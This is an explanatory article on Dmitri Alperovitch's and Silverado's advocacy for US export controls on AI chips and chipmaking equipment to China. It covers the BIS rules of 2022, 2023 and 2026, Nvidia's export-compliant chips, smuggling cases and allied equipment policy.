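# Dmitri Alperovitch's advocacy for US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment

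## Alperovitch, Silverado and the US chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Dmitri Alperovitch is an American cybersecurity executive and foreign-policy author who has argued since 2022 that the United States should keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. He favours doing this through export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces such rules. BIS issued a broad set aimed at China's chip industry on 7 October 2022 and tightened it on 17 October 2023.

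Alperovitch co-founded the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and was its chief technology officer. In 2021 he co-founded Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank that he chairs. Silverado was meant to bring "a venture capital mindset" to preserving American hegemony, according to CyberScoop's October 2022 interview *Dmitri Alperovitch on Taiwan, China and Putin's probing cyberattacks*. He also hosts a podcast, *Geopolitics Decanted*, and wrote *World on the Brink* (2024). The book argues that the United States and China are already in a cold war, according to Semafor's *Dmitri Alperovitch says Washington on Cold War footing against China* (2024).

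The Silverado Policy Accelerator works on cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, geopolitics, and the overlap between ecological and economic security. It lists four aims on chips: more manufacturing in the United States, action against practices that distort the market, protection of American technology from adversaries, and more demand for American products. It pursues them by publishing trade data and reports, filing comments with government agencies and testifying at hearings. Sarah Stewart, the chief executive, gives much of the testimony, and Andrew David runs the research, so much of Silverado's chip work is theirs rather than Alperovitch's.

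### How an advanced chip is made

To design a chip, engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software. The three leading suppliers of this software are Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that all three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though the German group Siemens owns Mentor. Many chip designers, including Nvidia, own no factory and send the finished design file to a fab, often one owned by TSMC in Taiwan.

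The fab builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Developing removes part of the coating, and an etching machine cuts away the film exposed there. Other machines clean the wafer, check it for defects and implant ions to change how the silicon conducts. The cycle repeats dozens of times before the fab cuts the wafer into chips, which go on to testing and packaging.

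Each kind of chipmaking machine is specialised and has few suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan leads in machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. These companies refined their products over decades alongside the fabs that used them, so a newcomer has to match their know-how as well as their hardware. CSIS found no advanced fab that could do without American technology. In Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, Alperovitch said China would also have to reproduce Japanese chemicals and the fabs of Taiwan and South Korea, and estimated that all of this would take "well over a decade, if not more".

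Lithography sets the limit on how small the circuits can be. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k is a factor that depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. They can print lines about 38 nanometres wide. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33 and reach about 13.

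A country with immersion DUV machines but no EUV can still make fairly advanced chips, though less economically. Its fabs can split one layer's pattern across several DUV exposures to get finer lines, but this adds steps, defects and cost. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips with DUV alone. (The figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any part.) Leading fabs have relied on EUV since the 5-nanometre generation.

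### The October 2022 rules

The first restrictions, which became public at the start of September 2022, were letters from the Commerce Department to Nvidia and AMD limiting sales of their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chip designers. The October rules addressed this concern by also targeting chip design, manufacturing and toolmaking.

For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

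- **Processing.** Trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to come to 4,800 or more. A chip doing 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second reached the line, and so did one doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations.
- **Interconnect.** The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, leaving aside volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

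BIS included the interconnect condition because training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. BIS was targeting data centres, and a powerful chip that communicates slowly is better suited to a games console. The agency would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement came close to a ban for Chinese buyers.

The equipment controls worked on two levels. BIS listed eleven types of deposition machine, many of them for laying down cobalt or tungsten, that needed a licence for any buyer in China. It also imposed a much wider control based on the customer. Any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, now needed a licence if the exporter knew it would help make chips at a Chinese fab working beyond certain lines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and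 Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives them:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would review licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs with a presumption of denial, and those for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. The customer-based control most affected fabs that had already passed a technology threshold. It blocked the 14-nanometre plant of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from buying even older American tools that other Chinese fabs could still buy. BIS also required licences for items meant for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China.

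From 12 October 2022, the rules also required "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before shipping, helping to ship or servicing items for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the item itself lay outside US export law. An American engineer now needed permission to repair a wholly foreign machine at such a fab. BIS justified this by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial industry to the armed forces and makes it hard for suppliers to know where their work will end up.

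The measures reached furthest through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad. The version for advanced computing has three conditions. The item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must be a chip above the thresholds, a computer containing one, or an item in certain related categories. The seller must also know that it is bound for China. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip with American software and has it made in Taiwan on American machines, the chip cannot lawfully be sent to China without a US licence, even though it has never been in the United States. BIS wrote a similar rule for supercomputers and another for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special licensing.

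### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 thresholds

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, needed a licence because it met both thresholds in the chip test. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other threshold.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800. A Chinese distributor listed its interconnect speed as 400 gigabytes a second, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Its other key specifications were the same as the A100's or virtually unchanged, according to reports gathered in HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. On those figures, the A800 still scored 4,992 for processing but fell short of the interconnect threshold. Under the new thresholds, a chip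 needed a licence only if it met both, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met "the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". Fortune (2023) reported that the company, which stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, made a similar change to the H100, the A100's successor.

A year later BIS dropped the interconnect condition, having concluded that chips below the old line could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the condition with two measures. The first, total processing performance, is close to the old processing score. It is twice the trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, times the bit length. For the A100 that is 2 × 156 × 16, again 4,992. The second, performance density, divides this total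 by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic. It is meant to stop a buyer from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips.

| Data-centre chips sent to China from November 2023 | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence, presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | any |
| Full licence, presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
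| Advance notice to BIS, which may object | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS, which may object | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A100 and the A800 both fall in the top row, whatever their interconnect speed. With a die of 826 square millimetres, they have a density of about 6.04, so they meet the second row too. If the score were cut to 4,700 on the same die, the density would be 5.69 and the chip would still need advance notice. The score would have to fall below 2,400, less than half the A100's, for the chip to be exported freely. That meant giving up much more performance than slowing an interconnect did, but it left room for a large, deliberately weakened chip.

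The control did not cover chips below the 4,800 threshold if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Above the threshold, exporters of such chips only had to give advance notice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card as an example.

BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. By CSET's reading of the rules, BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but probably grant one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there. Fabs now had to investigate a customer further if its chip design had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies could still use controlled chips remotely through American cloud providers, and BIS asked for public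 comment on how to address this.

### What changed for equipment in 2023

A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls. BIS abolished the separate 2022 category for deposition machines, moved its contents into two existing entries on the control list, and added many more tools to those entries. The additions, listed in the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), include machines for etching, ion implantation, annealing and wafer cleaning, and equipment for making the masks used in EUV lithography. BIS also extended the licence requirement, which had applied to China and Macau, to 21 other places under US arms embargoes.

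The additions brought the US list closer to those of Japan and the Netherlands. However, CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* notes that BIS went further than the Dutch government had on some DUV lithography machines.

BIS extended the limits on US persons to advanced fabs outside China whose owners had their headquarters in China. But it exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or in a group of friendly countries, provided no owner from China or another embargoed country held a majority. An American at a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could resume work that the 2022 rules had put in doubt, if the employer's government allowed it. BIS also excluded late steps such as testing and packaging, so long as they did not change a chip's technology level.

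### What Alperovitch and Silverado said at the time

Alperovitch welcomed the October 2022 rules within about a week. In the CyberScoop interview he called them "quite unprecedented" and said they were "effectively going to cripple the Chinese chips industry", because the industry depended so heavily on imported technology. He thought they might slow China down "potentially for a decade or more". He approved because he saw China's dependence on Western chips as a deterrent to an invasion of Taiwan. The interview is undated, but Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Dmitri Alperovitch on Taiwan, China and Putin's probing cyberattacks* (2022), a notice linking to it, is from 14 October.

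The next day he released a podcast episode, Geopolitics Decanted's *How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector* (2022). He and Stewart, then Silverado's executive director, interviewed Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. According to the published description, the rules are "now crippling" Chinese semiconductor companies and are among the most important steps the United States could have taken to deter an invasion. Silverado promoted both the interview and the episode in its newsletter, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Policy Uncorked* (2022), on 18 October.

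There is little record of Alperovitch's view of the revised rules of October 2023. The Silverado Policy Accelerator's list of its semiconductor work includes no statement by him on them. It does include a Bloomberg article of 25 October 2023 headlined "Think Tank Urges US to Get Even Stricter With China Over Chips", and the next day Silverado published a report on China's foundational chips, which are made with older processes. Neither shows what he thought of the new thresholds. In December he interviewed Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, for the podcast. Speaking to Quartz about the controls as a whole, he said the United States "woke up to this problem", began controlling exports, "particularly on equipment", and persuaded its allies to do the same.

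## Why Alperovitch wants advanced chips kept from China

Since October 2022, Alperovitch has argued that China has more to lose by invading Taiwan if it must buy its chips from the West. When he testified to Congress in April 2026, he relied mostly on a different argument, about AI. He said that compute determines who leads in AI, and that the leader may soon gain an advantage that nobody can overcome. Both arguments support tight controls, but not quite the same policy.

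### Dependence as a deterrent

His argument about Taiwan starts from a forecast he gave CyberScoop in 2022, that the controls might set China's chip industry back by a decade or more. During that time China would have to buy many of its chips from companies under American or allied jurisdiction, and an invasion would put that supply at risk. In an interview published on 1 May 2024, he told Semafor that Washington should shut off China's chip production so that the country would be "dependent on buying chips from us". Two days earlier the Washington Post had published an article by him headlined "How the right U.S. chip strategy can keep Taiwan free".

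An obvious difficulty is that many of the chips come from Taiwan. TSMC makes an estimated 90% of the world's advanced chips, so China might hope to end its dependence by capturing the company's fabs. Alperovitch dealt with this in a four-part plan that he outlined to Quartz in 2024:

1. Keep China from making its own advanced chips, by stopping it from buying, maintaining and operating American, Japanese and Dutch equipment.
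2. Tell China that it would not gain control of TSMC's fabs by invading, whether or not the United States fought. Sabotage was one method he mentioned. Another was to cut off maintenance, new machines and chemicals.
3. Build more fabs outside Taiwan, so that other countries rely on it less. He said American subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, and the foreign schemes that followed, had produced about $1.2 trillion in public and private commitments outside China.
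4. Warn China that after an invasion it could not buy chips anywhere. The United States would enforce this with the foreign direct product rule, which it had already used against Russia.

Most of the plan has to happen before an invasion, although Quartz presented it as a response to one. A warning deters China only if China hears it in advance, and new fabs take years to build.

In ChinaTalk's *Cold War II Grand Strategy*, an interview about his book *World on the Brink*, Alperovitch said the years from 2028 to 2032 could be the most dangerous of the century. He expected Xi Jinping to have completed a political transition by late 2028 and noted that Xi would be 79 in 2032. By the mid-2030s, he thought, Taiwanese, Japanese and allied defences would make an invasion nearly impossible. On that timetable, the controls would not have to work as a deterrent forever, since a decade's delay from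 October 2022 would cover nearly all of the dangerous period.

Alperovitch saw chips as only one means of deterring an invasion. He told ChinaTalk that deterrence is about influencing one man's mind and that nobody knows what would be enough, so the United States should use every means it has. He thought even a 5% chance of invasion justified this, given the damage a war would do. He told Quartz that estimates of the economic damage ran as high as $10 trillion.

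The book calls the wider policy "unidirectional entanglement", meaning that China should depend more on the United States and the United States less on China. Alperovitch therefore opposed a complete break in trade, which would leave Washington with no leverage. He told ChinaTalk he was willing to sell China "almost any chip except the really advanced GPUs", the processors used for AI. He would not sell it any chipmaking equipment.

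The exception for AI chips does not follow from the Taiwan argument, so Alperovitch needs a separate argument about AI to justify withholding them. The United States cannot threaten to take away chips that China never receives, so selling China AI chips should add to American leverage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, draws roughly that conclusion. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes him and his allies as arguing that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

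### How AI moved to the centre

Alperovitch did not mention AI when he discussed the new controls with CyberScoop in 2022, but by 2024 it had become more important in his thinking. His book lists AI, biotechnology, space and green energy as the four technologies that will decide the century, and treats chips and critical minerals as essential to all of them. He told ChinaTalk that the American lead in AI was not large but was growing because of the export controls.

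Alperovitch said he was at first sceptical of AI because he had spent much of his career on machine learning and knew its limits. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, changed his mind. He did not want China to build AI models, but he was willing to let it use American ones if it did not use them for its military or to surveil its own people.

By 16 April 2026 the emphasis had shifted much further. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2026) told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the contest with China "all comes down to compute". He did not mention an invasion of Taiwan. The hearing's title, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", partly explains this, and he did not withdraw his earlier argument. He did discuss dependence, but this time as a danger to the United States. He warned that if China came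 to dominate foundational chips, it could withhold them in retaliation for the controls on advanced ones.

### The compute argument

Alperovitch credited compute with virtually every meaningful improvement in AI over the past decade. He said that China and the United States both have talented researchers and plenty of money, and he ruled out data because leading models trained on general data routinely beat smaller models trained on specialised data. He quoted the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who had said that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's problem and that funding never had been. DeepSeek, he added, needed twice the computing power of its foreign competitors to get the same results.

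Some of this reasoning is hasty. The success of large general models shows that size matters, but not that data is plentiful. A developer that needs twice the compute for the same result may have weaker methods as well as weaker chips. The founder's complaint better supports the narrower claim that a leading Chinese developer found good chips harder to get than money.

Alperovitch also points to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He described a threshold at which AI begins to "meaningfully accelerate" its own improvement, and said the first country to cross it would enjoy "a compounding advantage that may never be closed". If so, even a temporary lead in compute could have permanent effects, and chips sold to China now could determine which country crosses first.

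Alperovitch asserted that the lead would last without arguing for it, and this is the most disputed part of his case. Rhodium Group treats self-improvement as a spectrum, since AI developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chip operations. It thinks models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be near. It considers it unsettled whether such models would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, a country that starts behind has more time to catch up, and the case for refusing every sale is weaker.

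Other supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, also have a reason that Alperovitch did not give in April. According to Rhodium, they think self-improving AI is dangerous enough that the United States should slow its own AI development, and that it can safely do so only if China slows down too.

Alperovitch compared selling AI chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. He said nobody in 1962 would have licensed even America's second-best rocket technology to Moscow, and he called it "ridiculous" to think that doing so would have made the Soviets "addicted" to American space technology. Yet his Taiwan argument relies on a similar dependence for ordinary chips. The two views are consistent if AI chips, unlike ordinary ones, help China win a race that may have a permanent winner. His opposition to selling them therefore depends heavily on the claim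 about self-improvement.

### What he asked Congress for

Alperovitch called for the government to grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China, "period". He then recommended the AI Overwatch Act as "a sound framework" for this. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the bill in December 2025, when the Trump administration was moving to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, which is weaker than the H200.

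The bill as introduced would still allow sales, but the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving a licence. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, notes that arms sales have gone through the same process since 1976. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so a president determined to allow a sale could usually do so. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would also terminate licences already granted.

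Alperovitch's two positions are compatible if he sees the bill as a second-best measure that would make licences rarer, but he did not say this. The bill has since moved closer to his demand for "no licenses". McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on 5 December in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that it would codify restrictions on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. McGuire expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year. A time-limited restriction on Blackwell chips would still fall short of Alperovitch's demand.

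He also wanted a complete ban on supplying electronics "of any type" to Chinese companies designated as military end users. He gave the example of Tencent, the internet company, which he said the Defense Department had designated. His footnote cites the January 2025 list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, which the Pentagon draws up under section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act. BIS keeps a separate Military End-User List, and exporters need a licence to send certain goods to companies on it. The Pentagon's list mainly affects defence contracting and does not by itself create an export licence requirement, so his footnote does not show that Tencent would fall under the ban he proposed. Congress could resolve this by applying the ban to companies on the Pentagon's list.

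Applying the ban to Tencent would also be a marked change from 2024, when Alperovitch was willing to sell China almost any chip. In 2026 he reasoned that Chinese law can compel any company in China to help the military and intelligence services, so no company there is reliably civilian. Existing US rules forbid "support" for certain military and weapons uses. Alperovitch concluded that an advanced AI chip sold to any Chinese company could end up providing such support, and he wanted Congress to write this into law and empower BIS to act on it.

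His other chip-side demands were about enforcement:

- **Civil penalties.** Criminal cases are slow and need strong proof. He wanted BIS to make more use of civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. A violator could face fines, lose its export privileges and its place in government procurement, and have its name published.
- **Location checks.** He supported the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced. It would give exporters, and potentially BIS, more data on where chips are after sale. He stressed that this would help investigators and would not switch off a chip in the wrong country. In July 2025 he had proposed a method of his own that he said needs no GPS receiver or communications hardware in the chip.
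- **Identity checks on cloud customers.** Chinese companies can train models on chips in other countries without importing any. He pointed to plans by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to assemble computing power in Malaysia with Nvidia Blackwell systems and a company called Aolani Cloud. "Know your customer" rules would make cloud providers find out who was renting their machines.

He also called for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He wanted the FBI to work with American AI companies to stop Chinese actors from using fake accounts to send millions of queries to the companies' models.

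### The smuggling cases

Alperovitch supported the enforcement demands with four recent Justice Department cases. Three concern smuggling and one concerns stolen designs.

| Case | What he reported | Sum | Status in his testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Florida front company | 400 Nvidia A100s sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Nearly $4 million in payments from China | Allegation; four people charged |
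| December 2025, "Operation Gatekeeper" | Exports and attempted exports of Nvidia H100s and H200s by a Texas businessman and his company | At least $160 million in chips; over $50 million in payments from China | Stated as fact; charges against two other people |
| January 2026, former Google engineer | Theft of more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and related hardware | None given | Conviction on 14 counts |
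| March 2026, Super Micro Computer | AI servers sent to China through a Southeast Asian front company | About $2.5 billion | Allegation; indictment of a co-founder and two others |

The Super Micro case accounts for more than nine-tenths of the money in the three smuggling cases, and the indictment had been public for only four weeks when Alperovitch testified. He also described the $2.5 billion inconsistently, in one passage as the value of servers allegedly diverted to China and in another as the alleged operation's sales since 2024. Those amounts are the same only if every server sold went on to China.

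Alperovitch used the smuggling cases to show how badly China wants compute and how poorly the United States enforces its rules. They are reasonable evidence of both, even though the largest has not been tried. They also complicate his statement that the controls have "prevented China from closing the compute gap", because every smuggled chip narrows that gap.

### US policy in 2026

The government had already moved away from Alperovitch's position on licences before he testified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export some advanced chips to China. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The processing limit is more than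 four times the 4,800 at which the October 2023 rules presumed denial, and is high enough for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to qualify.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s in China than in Malaysia.

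Alperovitch probably had this policy in mind when he told the committee that the United States was in some cases "actively undermining" its own advantage. The January rule already had versions of two features he praised in the AI Overwatch Act: protection of American supply and safeguards against military use. The bill mainly added a chance for Congress to object.

Policy on remote access has moved closer to Alperovitch's position. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on the problem in October 2023, and a rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese and other restricted users from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

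Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100s or 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 each. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres. Operators already exceeding the threshold for such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

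BIS also extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded qualifying American-owned buyers. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in the smuggling cases that Alperovitch cited.

The remote access rule is narrower than his demand. He wanted to stop Chinese companies from training models on chips abroad, but the rule lets them rent compute below the threshold and allows BIS to license amounts above it. To comply, operators will need to know who owns their customers, but the rule does not impose a general duty on cloud companies to check identities.

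Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows why ownership is hard to check. McGuire, citing New York Times reporting, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean entity. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

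In a November 2026 post on X, Alperovitch called Megaspeed a Chinese shell company that had illicitly funnelled billions of dollars of compute to Chinese AI developers, and alleged that Huang almost certainly knew. Huang told senators in December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. BIS added the company to the Entity List on 23 November, but investigators have not yet established how many chips reached China or what Nvidia knew. McGuire also points out that a gap in the controls still lets suppliers sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms in the United States.

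Rhodium Group estimated the effect of a policy package close to Alperovitch's by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Strictly enforcing against smuggling and remote access and ending H200 licences would raise the American advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve times. By 2030 the result would depend mostly on how many chips China could make itself. The advantage would reach 17 times if Chinese production grew slowly but only five times if it grew fast. It would also be five times if Chinese production grew slowly but a looser policy let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies.

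## What he wants done about chipmaking equipment, allies and servicing

In his April 2026 testimony, Alperovitch said that controls on finished chips "mean little" if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan keep selling China the equipment to make its own. He asked for controls on DUV lithography machines, for allied rules that match the American ones, and for American fabs to get priority for scarce equipment. He also endorsed the MATCH Act, a bill introduced two weeks earlier to tighten equipment controls and align allies' controls with American ones.

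### China's equipment imports

China imported $10.7 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2016 and a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to figures Alperovitch gave Congress. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) puts the 2024 total at $49.2 billion, up 17% from 2023. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) reports that growth slowed to 4% in 2025. Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources that year, followed by Singapore and the United States.

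The American share of these imports fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025. Alperovitch concluded that US controls alone are not enough, and the figures support him, since more than nine-tenths of the equipment now comes from elsewhere. The value of imports from the US still rose, from $2.5 billion to about $4.6 billion, because the market grew so much. The 9% probably understates the role of American companies, because American toolmakers manufacture in Singapore and customs data record where a machine comes from, not who owns the factory.

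The import totals also mix tools for advanced chips with tools for foundational ones, so they cannot show how much of the equipment helps China make AI chips. Silverado's staff took the record 2025 total as a sign that China was adding foundational capacity. Alperovitch cited the same total when he warned that China was acquiring the means to produce "the most advanced chips". Both may be right, but neither conclusion follows from the total alone.

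A breakdown by type of machine would help only a little. Lithography was the largest category in 2025, but it includes machines with very different capabilities, and many tools work equally well on old and new processes. To tell which processes a machine is used for, an analyst would need to know which fab received it and what it makes there. Some buyers may also have been stockpiling. Chinese companies bought equipment as fast as they could before the October 2022 rules, and the prospect of new controls gives them the same reason to buy quickly now.

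### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The United States issued the October 2022 rules before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that Washington wanted to act before China bought more machines, and to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. The risk was that Dutch and Japanese companies would develop replacements for the American tools. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace those tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

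In late January 2023 the three governments reached what some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They published no text, probably to avoid provoking Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources said the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from filling the gap left by American suppliers.

The Dutch government had already stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, so its new restrictions concerned immersion DUV. *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), an analysis by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, notes that ASML needs a licence for certain more advanced immersion machines. Other immersion machines remain on sale to China. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 categories of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning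 and inspection. The Japanese rules formally apply to every destination, not just China.

The American rules are broader because they also restrict almost anything an American company sells to an advanced Chinese fab. A Japanese competitor may be free to sell the same fab an etching machine that is not on Japan's list. TrendForce points out that Chinese companies can also order foreign equipment for an older plant and later use it elsewhere in the group. The three countries' rules on maintenance differ too, and American suppliers generally face the tightest limits.

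DUV sales were still continuing when Alperovitch testified. Four days later John Moolenaar, chairman of the committee that heard him, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as autumn. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that Moolenaar urged the administration to curb such sales.

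### Incentives first, American jurisdiction as a backstop

Alperovitch wants Washington to "incentivize our partners" to adopt complementary controls, and to have diplomatic tools and the foreign direct product rule ready to get them to do so. He called the rule a backstop, which suggests he would use it if persuasion failed. He did not say what the incentives should be or how long allies should have to comply.

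In its 2024 interview with Alperovitch, Quartz confused two legal tests. It described the foreign direct product rule as a ban on goods made with "a certain percentage" of American intellectual property, but that rule depends on whether American technology helped to make the product. The percentage test is part of the separate *de minimis* rule, which covers foreign-made goods when controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value. That share is usually 25% for goods going to China, but BIS can lower it to zero for particular products.

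A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could remove American parts from a machine until their share fell below the *de minimis* threshold and still need a US licence because it had used American software to design or build the machine. To avoid both tests, it would have to replace American technology in the production process as well as in the machine.

According to TrendForce, the Dutch government supports controls on sensitive chip technology but wants the Netherlands and the European Union to make the licensing decisions. Using the backstop would override that preference, so Washington could lose some of the cooperation that Alperovitch wants to win with incentives.

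### Older tools and foundational chips

The Silverado Policy Accelerator had asked for controls on older equipment well before Alperovitch's testimony. Its report *Foundational Fabs* (2023) came out nine days after the October 2023 rules. It found that foundational chips accounted for about three-quarters of the world's capacity at foundries, which are fabs that make chips for other companies. Export controls didn't cover most of this business. Chinese companies could charge over 30% less than foreign competitors for some products, which Silverado attributed to subsidies and other state support. Silverado expected them to take market share as Chinese steel and solar companies had.

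The three-quarters figure is for the whole world's capacity, not China's share. TrendForce estimated that mainland China had 31% of the market for mature processes in 2023, behind Taiwan with 44% (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). In 2026 Silverado cited a Bloomberg estimate that China would have more than 40% of foundational capacity by the early 2030s.

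Silverado's report also criticised the policy that Alperovitch had welcomed a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank Calls for Multilateral Export Controls Over Low-Level Chip Tools* summarises the report's warning that restricting advanced equipment could push China to dominate foundational chips instead. Chinese chips would then be more likely to end up in American weapons, and experience making foundational chips could help Chinese companies move up to advanced chips.

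Silverado proposed that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and other allies agree to control lower-level tools together. Washington could offer allied chip companies partnerships on projects in the United States and elsewhere, partly with CHIPS Act money. Governments would also help equipment exporters find new markets to make up for lost sales in China. Silverado stressed that the United States must not impose these controls alone. It also wanted planned limits on American investment in China to cover foundational chipmakers, or at least to require that such investments be reported.

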